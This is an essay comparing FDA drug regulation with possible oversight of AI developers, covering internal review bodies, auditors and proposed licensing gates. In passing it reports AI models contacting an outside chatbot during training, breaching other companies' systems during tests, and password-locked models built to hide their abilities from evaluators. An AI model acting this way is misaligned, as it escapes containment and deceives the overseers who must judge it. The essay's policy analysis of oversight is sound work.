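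Wardell also looked for the harm that American caution should have prevented, found little, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained. Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the amendments, but Wardell wanted the FDA to keep its power and use it more flexibly, approving drugs earlier and monitoring them more closely afterwards. His survey is the weaker part of his evidence because it relied on doctors' impressions of drugs, the kind of evidence that the 1962 law had replaced with controlled trials.

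The best-known example is beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved propranolol, one of these drugs, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until well into the 1970s. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* claims that delays to beta-blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, but cites no study. Carpenter and Ting discussed an estimate of more than 10,000 deaths a year that had the same weakness.

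The death toll also depends on what American doctors prescribed before the approval. Once propranolol was on sale for one use, doctors could prescribe it for other uses, because the FDA controls what companies sell and claim but has little control over what doctors prescribe. Its late approval for high blood pressure therefore probably caused fewer deaths than a ban would have. Doctors could not do this with drugs that were not on sale at all.

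In 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson, who defended the 1962 law, challenged Peltzman at a hearing to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two beta-blockers. Nelson and the FDA replied that propranolol was a good substitute. But propranolol could be dangerous for people with asthma or heart failure, and the British drugs had milder effects on the heart and lungs.

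Practolol was a poor example for the critics because it damaged the eyes and abdomens of some patients. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. American patients avoided that harm because their regulator was slow, but the same delays left others without oxprenolol.

The FDA itself caused part of the delay. Agency staff told Seidman about an official who distrusted everything drug companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs. He could block approvals, and between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Management began to clear the bottleneck in 1970. The law stayed the same, but in 1974 Wardell told a Senate hearing that the agency had improved markedly, and the head of its drug bureau retracted its earlier denials of a drug lag.

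### How strict should the threshold be?

The drug lag debate is about how many useless drugs an agency should let through in order to approve more good ones. Suppose that half of the drugs tested work, and that a trial misses 20% of the working drugs at the standard 2.5% significance threshold. Raising the threshold to 25% would cut the misses to under 2% with the same number of patients.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
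|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 1 | 10 |
| 25% | 12 or 13 | about 1 |

The better threshold depends on the disease. If rejecting a working drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, the strict threshold causes about five times as much harm as the loose one. If approving a useless drug is ten times worse, the loose threshold causes between five and six times as much harm as the strict one.

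*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated these harms using national data on death and illness. For pancreatic cancer, which has few treatments and kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the FDA was too lenient. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

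They assumed that a useless drug always has side effects, so the high figures don't come from treating useless drugs as harmless. But they held the share of drugs that work constant, and a looser threshold could change that share. On Tetenov's figures for an average drug, a company testing a product it knew was useless would spend $119 million on phase 3 for a 25% chance of approval, and that chance would be worth about $200 million. Testing useless drugs would become profitable, and companies would probably submit more of them. A high threshold may still be right for pancreatic cancer, but the best figure is probably lower than they estimated unless the FDA can keep out such applications another way.

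A looser threshold could also hurt patients if it let through several useless drugs for the same disease, since a patient who takes one of them may miss the chance to try one that works. The FDA already adjusts its demands to the disease to some extent, as when it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide.

### How independent is the FDA?

Moving the gate to an agency does not remove pressure on the gate-holder. Kelsey had heard that, before her time, reviewers often went to lunch at expensive restaurants with drug company representatives. In 1960 the agency had only about a dozen medical officers reviewing applications, several of them half-time. The pay was low, and reviewers often left for drug firms, which wanted the same skills.

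Merrell's representative called Kelsey repeatedly. She later warned her superiors in a memo that some companies were applying too much pressure and that a reviewer who did not want to quit might give in. The 1938 rule had made pressure more effective because a company only had to wear down a reviewer until the deadline passed. After 1962, companies needed someone at the FDA to sign an approval.

User fees create another kind of dependence, because the industry negotiates the review targets with the agency. If the FDA kept missing its targets, it would be in a weak position in those talks. The targets also bring back some of the pressure of the old 60-day limit, although a drug no longer goes on sale automatically when the agency misses a deadline.

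Political pressure on the FDA pushed in both directions. In the 1970s, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Senator Edward Kennedy that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, said that congressional hearings criticising the approval of a drug were too frequent to count, but that he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve. Officials who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had reason to delay. The FDA also began to consult more committees of outside experts, which one of its officials, quoted by Seidman, described as a way to share the responsibility.

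An agency that is independent of industry can still judge its own performance too favorably. At the 1973 hearings, the FDA's witnesses said that no American lacked a valuable drug "known to be safe and effective", a phrase that excluded almost any drug the agency had not approved. They drew a conclusion about benefits and drawbacks without measuring either. The FDA changed its position only after Wardell, an outsider, compared its record with Britain's.

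Critics now disagree about whether the agency is too strict or too lax. Diana Zuckerman, who has advised the FDA and founded a research group that scrutinises medical products, said in the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Approved — And Ineffective* that the agency's scientific standards were often so low that it would be hard to lower them much further. She had been discouraged about the agency before but thought the last few years had been the worst. The same article links her concern to President Trump's orders that federal agencies deregulate and to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s record of unsupported claims about medicines and vaccines.

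The president chooses the commissioner, and the health secretary oversees the agency, so a company that cannot persuade the reviewers may try to persuade their political superiors. DeGette complained in July that those superiors had been making decisions that belonged to scientists.

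## Can an internal review replace an outside veto?

The FDA faces pressure from industry, Congress and the White House, so an internal review could be a fair substitute for it without being perfectly independent. But it would have to stop products that its own company wants to sell. Five tests help to judge whether a review body could do that:

1. Independence: the reviewers' pay and careers do not depend on their answer.
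2. Access: the reviewers see all the evidence, including results the company would rather forget.
3. Power to stop: management cannot overrule a refusal.
4. Fixed rules: management cannot rewrite the rules while a case is under way.
5. Public record: outsiders can read what the reviewers decided and why.

A company can mislead reviewers if they lack access to its evidence, and it can ignore their objections if they have no power to block a decision. If it can change the rules, it can turn a refusal into an approval without answering the objection. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether the review meets the other four tests.

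The FDA does well on these tests. Its reviewers lose no income when they refuse a drug, sponsors must submit reports of all their studies, and a company cannot sell a new drug while it appeals a refusal. But political appointees can influence decisions, and the agency did not start publishing most of its refusals until 2025.

### How drug companies judge their own drugs

Sponsors stop most drugs themselves, but that doesn't show whether they stop the right ones. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had products on the market, with early-stage companies, which had few or no other drugs to fall back on.

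Their model explains why an early-stage company might continue too long. Suppose a phase 2 trial costs $25 million, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $5 million. The trial is worth running only if the chance of success is at least 15% (30 ÷ 200). But a manager would continue at a 5% chance (10 ÷ 200) if he would lose a job and a reputation worth $20 million to him when the company dropped its only drug. Executives at a mature company also like to see drugs advance, but they have many to choose from and don't much mind which ones do.

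The results fit the model:

| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered phase 1 | 139 | 96 |
| Moved to phase 2 within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 59 (61.4%) |
| Average share of phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| Moved from phase 2 to phase 3 within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 8 (13.6%) |
| Share of all drugs later approved | 15% | 6% |

Early-stage companies moved a larger share of their drugs into phase 2 and a smaller share of those into phase 3. The ones with the most cash were the least selective. Those with at least $30 million moved 31 of 41 drugs into phase 2, and only one of the 31 went on to phase 3. Those with less cash moved 28 of 55 into phase 2, and seven of the 28 went on to phase 3. A company that has to ask investors for more money faces a kind of outside check, because investors can refuse.

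Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that early-stage companies were taking bigger risks for bigger payoffs. These companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and controlling for novelty and market size barely changed the result. Those that reached the market also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for mature companies' drugs, though only seven early-stage drugs got that far. The researchers could not observe managers' motives, so some managers may just have been too optimistic. Whatever the motive, patients enrolled in trials of drugs that a more detached judge would probably have dropped.

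More than 60% of the early-stage drugs had a larger pharmaceutical company as a partner, which usually helped pay for the trials. The partnered drugs moved into phase 2 at almost the same rate as the others, so having an expert with money at stake did not make the decisions stricter.

AI developers have some of the same incentives, but the largest ones are more like the mature drug companies. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while selling the previous model and preparing the next one. A developer with only one competitive model would find this much harder.

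### Why large companies also continue too long

Large companies also have trouble stopping projects. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, attribute the main obstacles to behaviour, culture and organisation. Companies set targets for how many projects should advance, and staff advance projects to meet them. The paper's proposed remedies include rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes and counting a well-judged termination as a success.

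Co-author Dennis Lendrem described such a decision in The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*. In 1990 he attended a meeting about whether to file an IND for a drug with unpromising data. Some colleagues opposed another toxicity study because it would cause delay and "might even yield further negative data". The company also had a quota of INDs to file that year. Lendrem wanted to run the study or drop the drug. The FDA could have put the trial on hold if the missing data mattered, but it could not have considered bad results from a study that had not been run.

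Sometimes a whole industry continues with an approach after it has failed in trials. Several companies developed BACE inhibitors, drugs meant to slow Alzheimer's disease by blocking an enzyme that helps make amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* reports that the third drug entered phase 3 after the first two had failed to show a benefit, and the fourth after the third had failed. It attributes these decisions to organisational pressure.

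That judgement benefits from hindsight, since stopping early saves money only if the company can tell at the time which projects are failing. A commentary on the article by Peck and colleagues, which ipsvirus reposted on a Chinese virology forum, gives examples of valuable drugs that a stricter company would have abandoned. Statins, which lower cholesterol, did not work in their first animal test, and the antidepressant Prozac failed its first phase 2 trial.

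AstraZeneca's research productivity was below the industry average, so it reviewed its 2005–2010 small-molecule projects and, from 2011, organised its decisions around five questions. Staff had to ask whether a drug had the right biological target, reached the right tissue, was safe enough, suited the chosen patients and had good commercial prospects. Managers also tried to encourage "truth seeking". The share of drugs chosen for development that completed phase 3 successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

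The improvement is large, but most of it probably came from choosing better drugs. It does not show that AstraZeneca became better at stopping, because a drug the company drops in phase 1 and one that fails in phase 3 both count as failures in these figures. Everyone who reported the figures was an AstraZeneca employee and shareholder. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credited the company with transparency but noted that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and suggested that new biology would be a more telling test.

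AstraZeneca also had strong reasons to reform. A drug that fails in phase 3 costs its maker a great deal, and even a drug that succeeds must satisfy the FDA. The company was getting better at predicting a decision it did not control. An AI developer, by contrast, may still sell a model whose danger it has misjudged.

### Ingredients that food companies clear themselves

A company's own review can be the last one a food ingredient gets before sale. In 1958 Congress required the FDA to approve food additives before sale but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). The exemption covered familiar ingredients such as vinegar. A company may also decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA.

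Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined the 451 decisions that companies voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They recorded who had judged each ingredient:

| Who decided that the ingredient was safe | Decisions |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 (22.4%) |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 (13.3%) |
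| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 (64.3%) |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 |

Ten people held 43% of the seats on the 290 panels, and one person sat on 128 of the panels. Experienced panellists may know the rules well and do careful work, but they also know who might invite them back. Neltner and colleagues did not determine whether any ingredient was unsafe, and said that a conflict of interest does not prove a decision was biased.

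The companies in their sample were probably better behaved than most, since they had chosen to show the FDA their reasoning. Manufacturers had cleared an estimated 1,000 other ingredients without telling the agency. Over the whole period, Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion when the FDA asked for a safety decision that it had not received. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that the caffeine was safe for that use. None had done this internal review, which the system relied on. One later submitted a determination that the FDA found inadequate, and the agency sent warning letters to all four.

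When the FDA does receive a notice, it may reply that it has no questions or that the company has not made its case. Even then, the company decides what to do next.

The Pew Charitable Trusts argued in *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) that the exemption had "effectively swallowed the law". On 10 August 2026, Health Secretary Kennedy announced a proposed rule that would make it mandatory to notify the FDA, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Holland & Knight reports in *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) that one of the FDA's reasons was that some products stayed on the market after the agency stopped evaluating their notices.

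The FDA's proposed GRAS rule would require companies to describe the ingredient, its uses and the evidence that it is safe, and the FDA would publish these notices. But a company could sell the ingredient while the agency reviewed its notice (The National Law Review, *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). The review could take up to 360 days. A company that sent no notice could also keep selling, though the FDA would be more likely to investigate it (Mondaq, *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). At an October webinar, FDA officials repeated that the exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026).

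Comments close on 9 December. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply with the notice requirement. Even if the FDA published the rule on New Year's Day, companies would have until September 2028. The proposal would greatly improve the public record, but the manufacturer would still decide whether its ingredient is safe enough to sell.

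### Committees that watch a trial from inside

Drug trials have an internal reviewer that works much better, the data monitoring committee. This small group of outside doctors and statisticians examines a trial's results while the trial is still running. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug, and the sponsor's staff should not know either. The committee can compare the two groups, so it may be the first to see that one is doing worse.

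*Predictive modeling of clinical trial terminations using feature engineering and embedding learning* explains that the committee can recommend ending the trial if patients are at risk. The committee usually works from a written charter that the sponsor adopts before the results come in. The charter may specify how large a difference in deaths would justify stopping.

In December 2006, the committee watching Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, counted 82 deaths among patients taking it with a standard treatment and 51 among those taking the standard treatment alone. The trial had about 15,000 patients, split almost evenly between the two groups. If the drug made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur just under 1% of the time. Pfizer, which had been promoting torcetrapib to investors days earlier, stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

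The sponsor of a drug trial chooses and pays the members of its data monitoring committee, but their pay normally doesn't depend on what they recommend, and they should have no stake in the drug. They see more of the evidence than management does. The sponsor doesn't formally have to follow their advice, but if it ignored a warning about deaths, it would have to defend that decision to ethics committees and to the FDA, which could put the trial on hold. Much of the committee's influence therefore comes from an outside veto. Its main weakness is that the public can't see its deliberations while the trial runs.

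A recommendation carries less weight when it concerns money rather than safety. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two phase 3 trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an independent committee's analysis suggested they were unlikely to succeed. Seven months later the company announced that a larger set of data looked better, and it later applied for approval. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, although its outside advisers had found the evidence inadequate. Biogen could legitimately reconsider, since nobody had found that continuing was too dangerous. But even a good committee could not settle the matter when the company and the regulator both wanted a different answer.

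### What happens when auditors stop choosing their answers

Who chooses and pays a reviewer can affect what the reviewer reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. A factory that disliked its auditor could hire another.

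The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

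Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but according to the independent checks, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were trying to make dirty factories look legal.

With the changes in place, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new way of choosing auditors rather than from the pay or the repeat measurements.

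Checking an auditor's gas readings was easy because two honest technicians would get much the same result. A biased auditor of an AI model's safeguards is harder to catch, since honest experts could disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. If anything, that strengthens the case against letting a developer choose its own auditor.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest internal veto. The company began as a charity, so when it wanted to restructure for investors, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions that gave formal standing to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company.

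OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. On safety questions, the directors must consider the company's mission and disregard shareholders' profits. The attorneys general also receive notice of major changes to the governance arrangements, so OpenAI could not dissolve the committee without their knowledge.

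This meets the power test for releases better than anything else in the AI industry. The other tests are harder to pass. After the restructuring, the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so its wealth rises with OpenAI's value. The committee depends on the company's staff for test results. Management can still rewrite the risk thresholds, as it did in August when it set the standard for a Critical model that was already awaiting release.

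There is almost no public record of what the committee has done. Soon after the agreements, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI announced this year's pauses as company decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee forced any of them, supported them or learned of them afterwards. If the committee had tried to stop Astra and failed, the public would probably not know.

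The power that the attorneys general described is also a power over release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. California's attorney general accepted OpenAI's promises in 2025 and sued the company over such incidents a year later. An effective internal veto should have made that lawsuit unnecessary.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors, a number that was to grow into a majority. This makes the trust more independent than a committee of ordinary directors, but its main power is choosing board members, and it cannot normally block a particular model.

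The trustees usually learn of a decision after management has made it, and a Risk Report needs their approval in only one rare case. Otherwise, trustees who thought a release was reckless would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and wait for the new ones to act. Customers could be using the model long before then.

The trust's position is not completely secure either. When Anthropic first described the arrangement, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The threshold was high, but the company wanted a way to correct a failed experiment. Since November, the company has also had to answer to public shareholders.

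The trust was in place in February, but it did not prevent Anthropic's management from dropping the promise to pause, the strictest rule in the policy. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and the argument for it was serious.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei pledged in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see much more than a tester who receives a finished model for a few days. The evaluator might watch how staff choose tests, ask why they discarded a result, and examine a model the company has not announced.

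The pledges give evaluators access to models. An evaluator can warn management that a model is dangerous, but management still decides whether to stop, and it can end a voluntary arrangement. Evaluators who depend on the company's invitation for their work may hesitate to antagonize it. What they can publish depends on the agreements they sign, which may let the company remove material it calls confidential.

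OpenAI's first four outside organisations began work in November, two months after Astra's release, so they had no part in that decision. Their early reports will be most useful if they describe disagreements, because outsiders would learn little from reading only that the company cooperated. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers published a detailed account of what OpenAI's agents had done, so an AI company can let outsiders report embarrassing facts. But another company had already disclosed that incident, whereas embedded evaluators may discover problems that nobody else knows about.

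### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 commits its six signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure but faces no legal penalty under the accord itself. Officials have since met the companies, and the signatories are supposed to hire their auditors by 31 December.

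The weak point is that each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. AI companies care more about their reputations than most factories do, and a large audit firm may refuse to risk its reputation on a false report. But auditors in Gujarat also had licences and reputations to lose. The signatories could remove much of the problem by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors, and a second auditor could repeat a sample of the tests.

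Even if the auditors' report is accurate, they cannot hold a model back. The board committee could if the full board gives it that power, but its members are directors who ordinarily answer to shareholders and can be outvoted by the rest of the board.

### The bodies against the tests

| Body | Independent? | Sees all the evidence? | Can stop the product? | Rules fixed during a case? | Public record? |
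|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for comparison | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Much of it |
| Drug company's own stage review | No | Yes | Only if management agrees | No | Little |
| GRAS panel | Weakly | What the company provides | No | Partly | Only if the company notifies the FDA |
| Data monitoring committee | Mostly | Yes, often more than the sponsor | Advises, with the FDA behind it | Mostly | After the trial, in part |
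| OpenAI's safety committee | Partly | Depends on staff | Yes, for releases | Partly | Very little |
| Anthropic's trust | Mostly | Depends on staff | Rarely | No | Little |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Potentially | No | No | Depends on their agreements |
| Accord auditors | Weakly | Depends on their contracts | No | No | Depends on their contracts |
| Accord board committees | Weakly | Potentially | Only if the board allows it | No | No duty known |

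The data monitoring committee comes closest to replacing an outside veto, but it still relies on one. OpenAI's committee has greater formal power, but outsiders cannot see whether it uses that power.

### The case for internal review

One advantage of internal reviewers is speed, which an agency would struggle to match. In September, OpenAI's automatic monitor caught a model in training contacting an outside chatbot, and the company stopped the run itself. An agency that needs weeks to read an application cannot respond that quickly, and a model can do harm long before anyone considers selling it.

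The people who trained a model also know which results look odd, which tests it has seen before and which safeguards staff built in a hurry. Few outsiders have that experience, and AI companies can pay those who do far more than a government can. An agency without enough experts might misunderstand the evidence and approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

The third advantage of internal review is secrecy. A company has good reason to limit who can reach its most dangerous models, because a thief who copied one could remove its safeguards. Staff may also write more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect competitors and lawyers to read their notes. Data monitoring committees weaken this argument, though, because their members handle secret results worth billions of dollars to investors and do not work for the sponsor. A few outsiders can usually keep a secret if access is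 strictly controlled.

Speed matters most when a company needs to stop, since restarting can usually wait. MacroGenics stopped enrolling patients in its cancer trial on its own judgement but needed the FDA's permission to resume. An AI company could divide these decisions in the same way, letting its own staff halt a model within seconds and an outside body decide when it may restart. The company would lose time on every false alarm, and some staff might hesitate to raise an alarm if they knew they could not restart the model themselves.

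## Could a drug-style gate be built for AI?

An outside body could decide when a halted model restarts only if a law gave it that power, and people who want such a law often point to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the comparison holds. They call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The power to refuse also gives the regulator a reason to check how companies run their tests.

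Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA and is the Carpenter in Carpenter and Ting. He and Ezell argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that the AI industry did not meet in 2024 but might meet later. They take no position on whether the system is the best way to regulate drugs.

### Where AI fits badly

The FDA knows what it is regulating, because a drug is a particular molecule. It also knows which companies make new drugs, since trials are expensive and a company needs a patent to profit. Its staff know where to look for most kinds of harm, such as the liver damage that researchers have spent decades measuring. Trials take place in hospitals, in front of doctors and ethics committees, so a company could hardly hide one. An unapproved drug is also hard to sell, because insurers normally pay only for products on their lists.

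An AI model is harder to define than a drug. After training a model, its developer can train it further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning) or wrap it in software that lets it plan, retry and use tools (scaffolding). Both can change what the model can do, and customers can often make such changes too. A regulator has to decide when the result counts as a new product. Reviewers will never catch up if every change counts, but if few do, a company could win approval for a mild version and then make it dangerous.

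Pooled evidence is weaker for an AI model than for a drug. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. People may use one AI model through dozens of products with different instructions and safeguards, so a fault in one product may reveal little about the others.

The next difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the worst harms are. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. They suspect that AI is worse, because nobody can list all the possible events. Testers who attack a model to find its faults can try only the attacks they have thought of. Banks ran into this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

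A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, but an AI model can also harm people who have never used it, for example by helping someone build a pathogen or attack a power grid. A model that is refused approval also remains dangerous because a thief could copy it and run it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf for years without hurting anyone.

A national gate would protect people less well from AI than from drugs. Americans can avoid a bad drug sold abroad by not buying it, but they cannot avoid an attack by a foreign model that way. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum rules matter far more for AI than for drugs, and they worry that developers will move to countries with lax rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European rules were once looser than American ones, and Europe moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it.

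They think the two greatest of these obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing, development and release, and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe.

### A scheme with four gates

*Certified Safe* (2024) answers some of these worries with a detailed design. It borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, and imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would pass four gates:

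1. **Compute report.** Early in the design, the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. Models that need more than 10²⁶ calculations enter the process. No model had reached that level when the scheme appeared.
2. **Training authorisation.** The developer describes the model, its training data and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how well the model will score on tests at several points during training. A board that includes independent experts checks the predictions before training may start.
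3. **Certification plan.** While the model trains, the regulator lists what it must satisfy before release, and the developer proposes tests for each item. Both documents and the finished model must be ready before formal testing begins.
4. **Deployment approval.** The developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The regulator, with full access to the model, repeats a sample that it has not announced. The approval names the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal.

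After release, the regulator would inspect the company, collect incident reports and retest the model as new techniques appeared. It could suspend or revoke the approval, or fine the company.

The predictions are clever because developers gain by making them accurate. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities risks a pause in training, and one that overestimates them has to pay for unnecessary safeguards. The board could stop a run if the model matched the best existing ones only a third of the way through training.

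This scheme is stricter than the drug system, since an AI developer would need explicit permission four times. *Certified Safe* wrongly assumes that the FDA approves each phase of human trials. The scheme could start by requiring approval only before release and add a training gate later, as models become more tempting to steal.

### How the two sides answer each other

The scheme defines the regulated product as the model itself, not the applications built on it. A developer that fine-tunes an approved model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator, which might repeat some of the tests. Carpenter and Ezell could reply that this covers only developers who report their changes. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model without reporting it.

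The computing threshold has a similar weakness, which *Certified Safe* concedes. The computing used in training runs was growing more than fourfold a year, so developers at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in only about 20 months. Better methods also let smaller models do what only large ones could do before. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion adjustable parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold would therefore catch more and more harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

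The dispute over unknown harms is narrower than it looks. Aircraft makers must meet thousands of specific requirements, such as a minimum rate of climb after take-off, and the FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Under the scheme, AI requirements would be written in the same way. But the FAA's list grew out of decades of flights and crashes, and *Certified Safe* admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list for AI or prove that a model satisfies it. It classes both as "deep" problems, which need much more work before the scheme could succeed.

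The two differ more clearly on enforcement. *Certified Safe* expects few developers to train a large model in secret, because the necessary data centres are rare and expensive, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that regulators might detect such runs through their use of computing power. Secret use would be harder to detect, because a developer could copy a model after an approved training run and have its own engineers use it. It could also win approval for one model and release another.

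Volkswagen did something like this with its diesel cars, fitting 11 million of them with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. It fooled regulators until an employee defied his supervisors and explained what the devices did. Researchers have built AI models that similarly hide their full abilities unless a user enters a password. The scheme's main defence is to protect and reward employees who report such tricks.

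A system like OpenAI's Control Room, which already stops a model from working without permission, could also help. A regulator could require one at every large developer and inspect its records, although the developer's engineers would still run it.

Developers would also have a financial reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a rich company needs the trust of the agency that will judge its next one. AI models go out of date faster than drugs, which should make the incentive stronger. The incentive did not stop Boeing from hiding what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. *Certified Safe* suggests that this is because aircraft makers depend less on a constant stream of new approvals.

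### What counts as first exposure?

The first drug gate comes after animal experiments and before the first human dose, when the drug can first harm a person. To copy the FDA's system, a regulator would need to identify the point at which an AI model can first harm people.

| AI event | Nearest drug event | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing in a sealed environment | Laboratory and animal tests | The seal may leak, and a thief can copy the model |
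| Tests with tools that could reach outside systems, and internal deployment | First trial in people | The people at risk have not agreed to take part |
| Limited release to vetted customers | Later trials | Customers use the model for their own ends, with no comparison group |
| General release | Sale | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |

The second row matters most. A model that only writes text for its testers can do little harm by itself. Once it can browse the web, run code or work in the company's own systems, it can affect people outside the test. An OpenAI security test in July affected Hugging Face, and Claude models entered other companies' systems during Anthropic's evaluations. None of these companies had agreed to take part.

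A gate at general release would have missed all of those incidents, because nobody was asking to release the models at the time. It would also miss a developer that used its best model to build the next one without releasing it. Anthropic and Google have both named automated research as a danger, so this case is plausible.

An AI version of the IND could close much of the gap. Before connecting a new model to tools, the developer would tell the regulator which tools it planned to use, how it would contain and monitor the model, and what would make it stop testing. The regulator would have a few days or weeks to object. After that, the developer could add new kinds of test by filing a plan for each, as drug sponsors do, without waiting again.

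The evidence would mostly concern the containment, because the tests are meant to find out how the model behaves. Paperwork alone might not have prevented this year's accidents, since the developers believed their test environments were closed and would have told a regulator so. Human experts could try to break out of the environment before the developer put a model in it. An outside team would have less reason than the developer's own staff to assume that the environment was secure.

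This first gate could be quick, like the one for drugs, because it would cover a few monitored tests rather than release to millions of users. But developers run tests constantly, so a regulator that tried to examine each one would either hold up their work or approve tests without looking. Instead, one application could cover many tests, as an IND covers many trials, and the regulator could still stop any of them.

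### What would replace the randomised trial?

Researchers could test one kind of AI danger with a randomized trial, as they test drugs. To learn whether a model helps amateurs make a weapon, they could give it to a random half of the volunteers, give the rest an ordinary search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of the task. The trial would take people and time, and the harmless task would have to be a good substitute for the real one. Researchers would also learn little from the trial about what the model might do on its own.

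Testers can run the model many times and count how often it misbehaves. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. Sample size limits drug trials in the same way. Even if all 3,000 people in a large phase 3 trial took the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would have about a three in four chance of not appearing.

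AI testers can run a model far more times than a hospital can recruit patients. But they would need about 30 million runs without misbehavior to show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10 million runs. A model that met that standard could still do so as often as once a day if it handled 10 million tasks daily.

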